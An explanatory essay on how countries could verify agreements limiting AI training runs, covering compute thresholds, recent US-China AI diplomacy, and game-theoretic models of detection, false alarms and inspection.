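# Verifying AI Training Agreements Between Countries, and Whether Partial Verification Can Sustain Restraint

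## What an AI training agreement would limit, and where talks stand

In an AI training agreement, countries would promise to limit, delay or report the computations that produce their most capable AI models. Verification means checking whether the other countries keep that promise. As of early December 2026, no publicly known agreement between countries limits AI training, so researchers' claims about verifying one are based on proposals, mathematical models, technical studies, and analogies with older weapons and environmental treaties.

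### Training runs and how to measure them

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The parameters start out more or less random, and a training run is the computation that adjusts them, often over weeks or months, until the model performs well. The term also covers later computation that substantially improves an existing model. Developers spread this work over thousands of specialised chips in data centres. After a run, the same chips can run the finished model to answer users' requests, which is called inference.

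The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as the multiplication of two numbers. There are two ways to work out the total. The first starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

With invented but realistic figures, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, achieve 40% of that in practice and run for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second way starts from the model. For the common type of language model, engineers multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six, because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 11.5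 trillion tokens would therefore also take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers tend to treat the numbers in the second calculation as trade secrets, but outsiders have some hope of observing the buildings, chips and power lines behind the numbers in the first. Most proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a country either must declare a training run or may not carry it out. Compute is the field's word for computing power, or for the chips that supply it. FLOP are only a proxy for what a model can do, and because better methods get more out of each operation, a fixed threshold allows more capable models over time.

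Algorithms and data are much harder to inspect than compute, because anyone can copy them in minutes and carry them across a border unseen. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, explains why compute is easier to inspect. Frontier training needs a great deal of it, an amount that has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and the chips sit in large facilities that use a lot of power. Suppliers can withhold chips, and inspectors can count them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of fairly few players. The Board adds that countries already fight over chips through export controls, because they can withhold them from one another. This complicates verification, since inspectors would be counting chips that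 rivals are trying to deny each other.

### What the parties might promise

The mildest promise is to give advance notice of large training runs. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that owns the data centre checks for this notice before granting access to the chips. Countries may still train whatever they like. The verifier has to establish that every run above the threshold matches a notice. Checking a notice against the data centre it names is easier than showing that no unannounced run took place elsewhere, which requires accounting for undeclared chips.

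A cap goes further and forbids training runs above a certain size, so the verifier must establish how many FLOP went into each model. Counting chips gives only an upper bound, since the 10,000 chips in the example might have spent their 100 days serving customers. A developer could also stop a run just below the cap, save the parameters, and resume the next month under another name. The cap therefore has to apply to all the computation behind a model, including what went into its predecessors, and the verifier has to trace that history.

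Under a full pause, the parties stop all large training for a set period or until they agree to resume. Some politicians already want this. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called in November 2026 for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The verifier has to establish that no large training is happening. This is simpler than verifying a cap in one respect, because any large run is a violation and its exact size hardly matters. But data centres would presumably keep serving users during a pause, so the verifier would need workload verification to tell training from inference on the same chips. An electricity meter would be enough only if the parties agreed to switch the chips off.

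Finally, countries could keep training but commit to safety work, such as running certain tests before release or devoting a fixed share of compute to safety research. The verifier would then have to establish that the developer ran the tests on the model it actually uses and reported the true results. Verifying a share of compute would require establishing what the chips were used for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders can verify compliance with safety protocols now or in the near future. It also says current methods for understanding a model's internals are inadequate for proving anything reliable about the model to another party. An inspector could therefore confirm that a developer followed the safety procedure well before anyone could confirm that the model is safe.

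### Three senses of "partial"

Partial verification can mean three different things. Detection may be imperfect, so that inspectors would catch, say, seven secret training runs out of ten. The agreement may be limited in scope, opening civilian data centres to inspection but exempting military ones. Or it may be limited in membership, so that the United States and China might check each other thoroughly while a third country with large data centres stays outside and trains without restriction.

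These gaps also need different remedies. Better sensors raise the odds of detection but don't help with an exempted military site, which only a new agreement could open to inspection. One gap can also make another worse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers could rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to evade checks based on hardware location, so those inside the agreement may be able to hide training in a country outside it.

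Countries also have to choose who does the checking. In bilateral verification, two countries inspect each other, using their own inspectors and national technical means, which are intelligence collection, such as by satellite, that does not need the other country's consent. If one country obstructs inspections, the other can do the same. In multilateral verification, a larger group usually gives the task to a common body. This helps countries without their own satellites, but every country has to trust the body with what it sees. Where rivals cannot agree on a third party, the Board finds it attractive to build the checks into the chips, but the experts it consulted disagree on whether this can work between states. Their estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

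### The case for pacing

Much of the pressure for some limit comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the request rests on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and having the option to pace development is a good way to deal with them. The worry is that models which build their successors could improve faster than defences against cyberattacks or engineered viruses, and faster than anyone's ability to oversee the models.

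Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI lists his three steps in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026): outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Only the third would call for verification between countries.

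IFP finds some empirical support for the argument's first claim and thinks the other two rest more on qualitative reasoning. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while the research organisation METR estimates in a simple forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Yet as of August 2026, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, and full automation might only keep the present trend going. A slowdown would also delay medicines and reduce economic growth. IFP therefore proposes a conditional rule, under which governments would specify in advance which automated research activities are dangerous. If a company crossed the threshold, incentives would push it to shift chips and staff towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI more widely.

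This proposal falls between a cap and required safety work, and would probably be harder to verify than either. Automated research consists largely of models writing code and running many small experiments. Much of this computation is inference, which could look much like ordinary service to customers. A limit on the FLOP of single training runs might miss it altogether. IFP acknowledges that the tools to verify such a limit on research do not exist. Its recommendations include building a fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration, developing ways for US intelligence agencies to monitor foreign compute unilaterally, and using the government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

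### What governments have agreed

That dialogue dates from President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to talks between their governments. The plan became more specific when President Xi visited Washington in September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches it in substance but uses the term artificial intelligence.

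The channel is a kind of hotline whose terms are not yet settled. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what type of incident would trigger it or what a notification would contain. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

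US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the next steps in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

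Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained this understanding. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned human control in general but no limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

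All of this concerns warning, testing practice and human control, and none of it limits training. The two governments have not publicly committed even to advance notice of large training runs, the mildest form of agreement.

Their reasons differ. Trump objects that the United States would lose its lead through restraint. On the day of the September summit he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). Five days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also that "we have to watch it" (VOA). But on 19 November he told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured moderate regulation for safety's sake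 and wanted to work together on sensible rules, according to *Trump*, a Reuters dispatch in German (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, 2026).

Beijing sounds more welcoming. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries had even more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should prevent its misuse and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). He also asked them to draw on their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". That was almost certainly a complaint about American chip controls, which Washington tightened again days before the Shenzhen meeting. Asia Times (2026) found Chinese state media and commentators going further, attributing American interest in AI talks to a fear of losing the race and predicting more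 controls on China. In his September remarks, Xi neither proposed nor rejected a cap on training.

The two presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami, on 14 and 15 December (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). Trump has said that Xi will attend, the Russian weekly АиФ reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AI is on the agenda as a field of innovation to promote. As of 4 December, the American presidency's priorities were lighter regulation, affordable and secure energy supplies, and innovation in AI and other emerging technologies, as quoted in *G20* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

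## How likely detection must be before cheating stops paying

A country that is thinking of cheating on a training agreement has to weigh what it could gain against the risk of detection. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives a way to calculate how high that risk must be. Suppose two countries have agreed to limit their training runs. Each can keep to the limit or race, which means training as fast as it can. From one country's point of view there are four possible outcomes, each with a payoff:

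- C, when both countries restrain themselves
- T, when it cheats undetected while the other restrains itself
- R, when both race
- S, when it restrains itself while the other races

Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI. The numbers below are invented, except for a few from named sources, so the thresholds calculated from them are only illustrative. They show which quantities matter and whether each raises or lowers the threshold, but they are not suitable as a standard for a treaty.

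### Temptation and mistrust

An agreement is worth having only if mutual restraint (C) is better than both countries racing (R). Most analysts think the worst outcome is holding back while the rival races (S). It is harder to tell whether a country would rather race alone and win (T) than have no race at all (C).

If T is above C, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get R, although both would have preferred C. Verification then has to deter countries that want to cheat. If C is above T, they face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather restrain itself as long as the other does, and will race only if it expects the other to. Here verification has to reassure each country that the other is not racing.

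Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task, is a trust dilemma. They adopt the assumptions of those who favor racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, a rival that learned of the project would have reason to attack it before it was finished. An AI able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a handful of people would have enough power to override the country's democratic institutions. So even a country that expected to win the race would do better under mutual restraint. If their table is read to match their text, the payoffs are C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and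 S = 0.

Suppose a country believes with probability q that its rival is restraining itself. Restraint pays qC + (1 − q)S on average and racing pays qT + (1 − q)R, so restraint is at least as good when

q ≥ (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S))

With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, this comes to 1/9, or about 11%, so a country should hold back even if it thinks its rival is probably racing. Katzke and Futerman don't calculate this figure, but it fits their conclusion that verification could be "far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible.

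The figure depends heavily, though, on how much worse it is to lose the race (S) than to run it (R). Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case scenario, yet their example puts S only one point below R. If S were −50, the country would need to be 86% confident. They could answer that a race may end in war or loss of control, which would make R nearly as bad as S.

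In another of their examples, the United States is close to building superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and it considers the two disasters equally bad. A state that cares only about survival would build it. By the same reasoning, verification that lowered the 20% risk to below 10% would remove that motive, even though it would leave real doubt about what China was doing.

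A report for RAND, an American research organisation, leaves open which dilemma applies. In it, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that are developing AI able to replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of coming first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. Before subtracting that cost, a country that accelerates alone gains

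g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is larger than c, and a coordination game (here, another name for the trust dilemma) if c is larger. In both games, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so Abraham and colleagues think countries need ways to verify restraint in either case.

The same payoffs also imply a confidence threshold of g/c for the trust dilemma. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, g is 2. A country then has to be 67% confident that its rival is restraining itself if c is 3, and 95% confident if c is 2.1. A trust dilemma can therefore require very good verification when the shared danger (c) only just outweighs the prize (g).

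Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the benefits and dangers the same way, but acknowledge that real governments may not. President Trump objected that restraint would make the United States lose its lead, which seems to imply that he ranks T above C. A government that mainly feared the race might then have to make an agreement with one that mainly wanted to win it.

Cooperation is harder to achieve in a second RAND model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" from AI breakthroughs, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike worsens the outcome. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes risks that build up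 over time, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended. In both RAND models, restraint therefore depends on a sense of shared danger. But if sabotage is the main temptation, checks on training alone would not cover it.

### The threshold for a single decision

In a prisoner's dilemma the country wants to cheat. Let p be the probability that its rival detects the violation in time to start racing too, so that the cheat gets R instead of T. Cheating then pays pR + (1 − p)T on average, and complying pays C. Complying is at least as good when

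p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

This is the deterrence threshold. The top of the fraction is the extra gain from cheating, and the bottom is what the cheat loses if detected. With T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 50%. It rises to 78% if T is 10 and to 96% if T is 50.

With Abraham and colleagues' payoffs, the threshold becomes 1 − c/g. If g is 2, the threshold is 90% when the shared cost c is 0.2 and 25% when c is 1.5. Governments that take the danger seriously can rely on weaker checks, so evidence about the danger might help an agreement as much as better sensors would. Sanctions can also lower the threshold. If they cut a detected cheat's payoff from 1 to −1, the 50% threshold would fall to 33%.

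S does not appear in the formula because only the victim bears it, but it matters a great deal to whether a country signs. A 50% chance of detection may be enough to deter a rival with the payoffs above, but if the rival cheats anyway, the victim has an even chance of finding out too late.

A bigger practical difficulty is that the threshold depends on the other country's payoffs, which that country has an incentive to misrepresent. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) describes an approach that maximises "excess deterrence", which amounts to building in a margin for error. The right margin for one country may be wrong for another. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, whose administrators wanted to use a technical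 measure of detection for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

### False alarms

Inspectors can also accuse a country that has done nothing wrong. A data centre serving an unusual number of users might look like one that is running a secret training run, and the rival might start racing in response. Let f be the probability of such a false alarm, and suppose it sends the compliant country to R. Complying now pays (1 − f)C + fR, and the threshold becomes

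p ≥ 1 − (1 − f)(C − R) / (T − R)

With the same payoffs and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the threshold rises from 50% to 55%. Complying is less attractive because a country that keeps its promise may still suffer the consequences of cheating, which lowers its average payoff from 3 to 2.8. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter by Avenhaus and Canty, points out that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms, especially since the inspected party complies in the great majority of cases.

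The two error rates are connected because a government decides how much evidence it needs before making an accusation. If it requires less, it will catch more cheats but also accuse more innocent countries. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, notes that a government could achieve perfect detection by treating any evidence as a violation, but the treaty would then collapse. He therefore objects to rating a system by its detection probability alone, as US intelligence agencies did in the 1970s when they called a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation "high confidence". If one system catches 75% of violations and raises false alarms 55% of the time, while another catches 60% and raises them 10% of the time, the first would rank higher on that scale, but only the second deters a country with the payoffs above.

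False alarms can also undo cooperation in a trust dilemma. If a country is 90% confident that its rival is complying, and a system catches 60% of violations but gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the rival is complying, one alarm should lower the country's confidence to 60%. That would be enough to start a race in the RAND example, which required 67% confidence, but not with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, which required only 11%.

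### When cheating goes on for years

Many violations are better described as repeated decisions than as a single one. A country might exceed a cap every year, gaining a little and risking detection each time. Let δ be the weight the country gives to the next period relative to the current one. If δ is 0.9 and a period is a year, a payoff next year counts for 90% of the same payoff now. Suppose the cheating country receives T in every period until its rival detects it, after which both countries race permanently.

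Complying forever is worth C/(1 − δ). The value of cheating, V, is this period's gain plus the weighted value of what comes next, which is endless racing with probability p and more cheating with probability 1 − p:

V = T + δ( pR/(1 − δ) + (1 − p)V )

Solving for V and requiring that it be no greater than C/(1 − δ) gives

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C) / (δ(C − R))

With T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is about 11% per period, compared with 50% for the single decision. It is lower partly because the risk repeats. A country that cheats for ten periods, with an 11% risk of detection in each, has a 69% chance of being caught overall. The threshold is also lower because a country caught cheating now loses every future year of mutual restraint.

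Weak checks are therefore enough when the gains from cheating come slowly and governments care about the future. If the discount factor δ falls to 0.5, the required chance of detection rises to 100%. δ can be low even when governments are patient, because it can also stand for the chance that the contest will still be open next period. If they think there is an even chance each year that someone will settle the contest, δ can't be higher than 0.5.

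Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result in the repeated version of their model, where the decisive technology may arrive in any round and end the game. Both countries start at the baseline pace, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. This threat works best when the technology is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and when staying at the baseline pace brings better returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. It cannot work unless each country finds out that the other has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues stress this requirement, but their model assumes it is met.

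The low threshold no longer applies if one successful violation is decisive. Suppose a secret training run would settle the race after six months. The rival country's chance of detecting it within those six months must then meet the one-shot threshold. With T = 5, a detection probability of 11% a month would just be enough, but with T = 50 it would have to be 41% a month. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models such a deadline as a "critical time", the longest interval within which inspectors must detect a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose.

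False alarms do more harm in a long agreement because they have more chances to occur. If any alarm leads to a permanent race, a false-alarm rate of 5% per period would end the agreement after 20 periods on average, even if no country cheated. It would also raise the probability of detection needed to deter cheating from 11% to 21%.

Economists have studied this problem in cartels. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled firms that agree to keep output low but can observe only the market price. When the price falls, the firms can't tell whether a member has cheated or demand is weak. They respond to a low price by raising output for a fixed time, then go back to colluding. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms have to go through with them even though they know everyone complied,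 because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

Two countries could do the same, for example by racing for five periods after an alarm before returning to restraint. With the same payoffs, δ = 0.9 and 5% false alarms, the average payoff per period would rise from about 2.4 under permanent punishment to 2.7. But the milder punishment deters less, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 21% to 37%. Racing is also harder to reverse than a price war, because firms can cut output again but countries can't undo what they learned. If a short race might settle the contest, temporary punishment is much less attractive.

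### Adding weak checks together

Several detection methods can reach the threshold together even if none reaches it alone. Suppose four methods, such as satellite images, power records, chip sales and informants, each have a 20% chance of revealing a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. The chance that at least one reveals it is therefore 59%, which is above the 50% and 55% thresholds.

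Independence is a strong assumption, since a country that hides well from one method will probably hide well from the others. Suppose half of all violators are careless and half are careful. Each method catches 40% of the careless ones and none of the careful ones, so it still catches 20% overall. Together the four methods now catch only 44% of violators. If they always succeeded or failed together, they would catch 20%. Adding a fifth method that fails for a different reason may therefore raise detection more than improving one of the first four would.

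False alarms also add up. If each method has a 3% chance of giving one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 11%. A government could wait until two methods agreed, which would cut the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% but also cut detection to 18%. That detection rate would be far too low for a single decisive violation, but it would be enough in the repeated game with δ = 0.9, and the agreement would run much longer before a false alarm ended it. Extra methods also give inspectors more chances to see things that the host wants to keep secret.

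Sampling works in a similar way. If a country has declared 100 data centres and inspectors choose 30 at random, they have a 30% chance of visiting the one site that is breaking the rules. If five sites are breaking the rules, the chance of visiting at least one is 84%. Avenhaus and Krieger give the general formula for M sites, n inspections and r violations:

P = 1 − (1 − n/M)(1 − n/(M − 1)) … (1 − n/(M − r + 1))

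The formula assumes that inspectors will recognise any violation they see. A cheating country that knows the formula will put everything at one site if it can, so 30% is the safer figure to plan with. Inspectors could respond by visiting the largest sites more often, since a very large training run can't fit into a small site. They can't select sites that are missing from the list.

Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store of 100 sealed casks of used nuclear reactor fuel. Each fuel element inside contains roughly enough plutonium to raise concern about a weapon, so one broken seal matters. Inspectors take about five minutes to check a seal. They may visit at the end of each of the first three quarters, and they check every seal at the end of the year. To reduce the expected detection time to six months, they could check 84 seals on one visit, 50 on each of two visits, or 46 on each of three.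 The cheapest option depends on how much a visit costs relative to checking a seal. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, the operator complies if it would lose more from detection than it would gain by cheating for the expected detection time. An expected detection time of six months therefore deters cheating only if the loss from detection exceeds the gain from six months of cheating.

### How inspectors and cheats respond to each other

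So far p has been fixed. In practice, inspectors choose where and how often to look, and the inspected country considers this when deciding whether to cheat. Researchers first developed mathematical models of this contest, called inspection games, for arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats them as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which someone judges from noisy data whether a claim is true. In an inspection game, the inspected party may also manipulate the data, and the inspector can make only a limited number of checks.

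Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1, always reveals any violation, and is worth 20 when it finds one. If the inspector always looked, the other country would comply and the inspections would be a waste of money, but if the inspector stopped looking, the country would cheat. In equilibrium, both therefore act at random. The inspected country cheats 5% of the time, the rate at which an inspection's expected value equals its cost. With T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, the inspector looks half the time. Harsher punishment would let the inspector look less often but would not lower the 5% rate of cheating.

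The inspector can do better by announcing a random schedule and sticking to it. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel 2016) shows that the inspected party then complies instead of sometimes cheating, but only as long as inspections remain, so an inspector with a fixed quota would be unwise to use it up early. An international body with a published mandate and a guaranteed budget should find this kind of commitment easier to make than an intelligence agency, whose coverage the other country can only guess at.

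Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, analyses agreements with no outside enforcer and finds that the better the verification technology is, the less often countries will use it. A simple version of this result follows from the 50% threshold. If an inspection catches 60% of violations, it has to take place 83% of the time to deter cheating. If it catches 90%, 56% of the time is enough. A fall in the number of inspections may therefore result from better equipment rather than a loss of interest.

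O'Neill constructs a case in which a better test raises the rate of cheating from 12.5% to 14.3%. The new test lets the inspecting government avoid many false alarms with almost no loss in detection, so it becomes more cautious about accusing. The other country expects this and cheats slightly more often. Both governments still prefer the new test because the drop in false alarms matters more to them than the increase in cheating.

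In another of O'Neill's examples, a better test reduces cheating but makes the evidence of it harder to interpret. The old test catches 30% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of compliant countries. The new one catches 76% and wrongly flags 10%. Cheating falls from 53% to 12%. But when the new test signals a violation, the inspecting government should be only 50% sure that one occurred, compared with 63% under the old test. The government knows that fewer countries will cheat under the new test, so a larger share of the alarms must be false. Officials in the Reagan administration had asked for verification that kept ambiguity about Soviet compliance to a minimum. If they had judged the tests by how sure they would feel after an alarm, they would have chosen the old one, even though cheating is more than four times as common under it.

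## How long a country has to answer a secret advance

An earlier example gave a country six months, an invented figure, to detect a secret training run before the run settled the race. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate how long a country would have. He considers a leading country and a follower that have both agreed to pause frontier AI development, and works out the response window, which is the time between the start of a secret advance and the point when it is too late to respond. The window shrinks as the pause goes on, even if neither country cheats, because both keep installing chips. Checks that are good enough in the first year may therefore be too weak in the third.

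### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead suggests

The follower in Gan's model advances through its own research, at a speed that depends on its compute and on how much its existing models can help. It also learns from the leader, a process Gan calls diffusion. He assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

Suppose the follower is 60 points behind on some scale of capability and gains 10 points a month, 8 from diffusion and 2 from its own research. At that speed it would need six months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader has a raw lead of six months. If the leader halts, the follower covers the first 30 points in just under four months. By then diffusion brings only 4 points a month, and near the end it brings almost none, so the other 30 points take more than eight months. The follower draws level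 after 12 months, twice the raw lead. The general formula, if the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, is

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap when the leader halts, a is what the follower's own research adds each month, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio δG/a compares diffusion with own research at the moment of the halt. It is 4 in the example. The higher it is, the more the catch-up time exceeds the raw lead.

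The six and 12 months are also roughly the figures behind the paper's main results. They come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, in which a group of AI forecasters put the American lead over China at four to eight months. They thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. Gan infers from these judgements that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, a share nobody has measured directly. The estimate depends heavily on the lead. In the constant-speed formula, a four-month lead implies 94% and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

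A leader that pauses alone can wait at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it, but a mutual pause can last longer. In Gan's simulations, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If both pause and continue safety research, it falls to 27% after a 12-month pause, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures assume that the first country to develop the most advanced AI in the model also ends the danger from the other country's programme. Without that assumption, the probability after a 24-month pause is 79%.

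### What deters a breakout, and what countries will pay

The agreement itself is a game between the two governments. The leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. Monitoring finds a secret advance at an average rate of m per month. If a response has to come within w months, the chance of a finding in time is

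1 − e^(−mw)

For example, if the detection rate is 0.05 a month and the window is 12 months, the chance of detecting the breakout in time is 45%. The breakout succeeds unless the other country detects it early enough to be able to restart its own programme, which would leave both countries in a race.

The payoffs have the same letters as before: C for mutual restraint, T for an unanswered breakout, R for a race and S for waiting while the rival advances. Gan calculates them from chosen values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, which the countries split evenly unless one breaks out and takes it all. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same method gives T = 3.2, R = 1.0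 and S = 0.6.

The deterrence threshold from the previous section, (T − C)/(T − R), comes to 32% with these payoffs. To turn it into a rate of monitoring, Gan defines the temptation to break out as

ξ = ln( (T − R) / (C − R) )

which is 0.383 here. Deterrence requires m ≥ ξ/w, or about 0.032 findings a month when the window is 12 months. At that rate an average violation would go on for 31 months before anyone found it. It still deters, because a 32% chance of an early finding makes cheating no better than complying.

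There is also a limit to what the countries will pay. If η is the cost to each country of one unit of m, a country accepts the agreement only if what it pays is no more than its gain over racing, so m ≤ (C − R)/η. Gan sets η at 27, which puts the limit at 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if

w ≥ ηξ / (C − R)

The right-hand side is the critical window, 6.89 months in this example. If the response window is shorter than that, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than cooperation is worth.

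Deterring a breakout takes much less monitoring than stopping one. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter, but a country that tries anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, which is six times the deterrent rate and more than three times the most the two countries would pay for. Even if they spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout would succeed 51% of the time. This is a serious weakness if a country has misrepresented its payoffs, a risk discussed in the previous section.

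### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. In an honest pause, both countries keep their models at the same level and use the new chips to serve customers or do safety research. A secret programme that began in month 12 would therefore have no wider a gap to close than one that began on the first day, but it could use twice the research capacity.

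| Months into the pause | Follower's response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The window shrinks to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, better monitoring could still deter a breakout, but neither country would pay for it, so the agreement cannot be sustained. The visible gap between the two countries' models may stay the same as the window shrinks, so it is a poor guide to how much time is left. A fixed deadline for detection doesn't account for the shrinking window either. If the parties agreed at the start that inspectors must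 find a violation within a year, a finding after ten months would meet the deadline, but in month 12 the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up.

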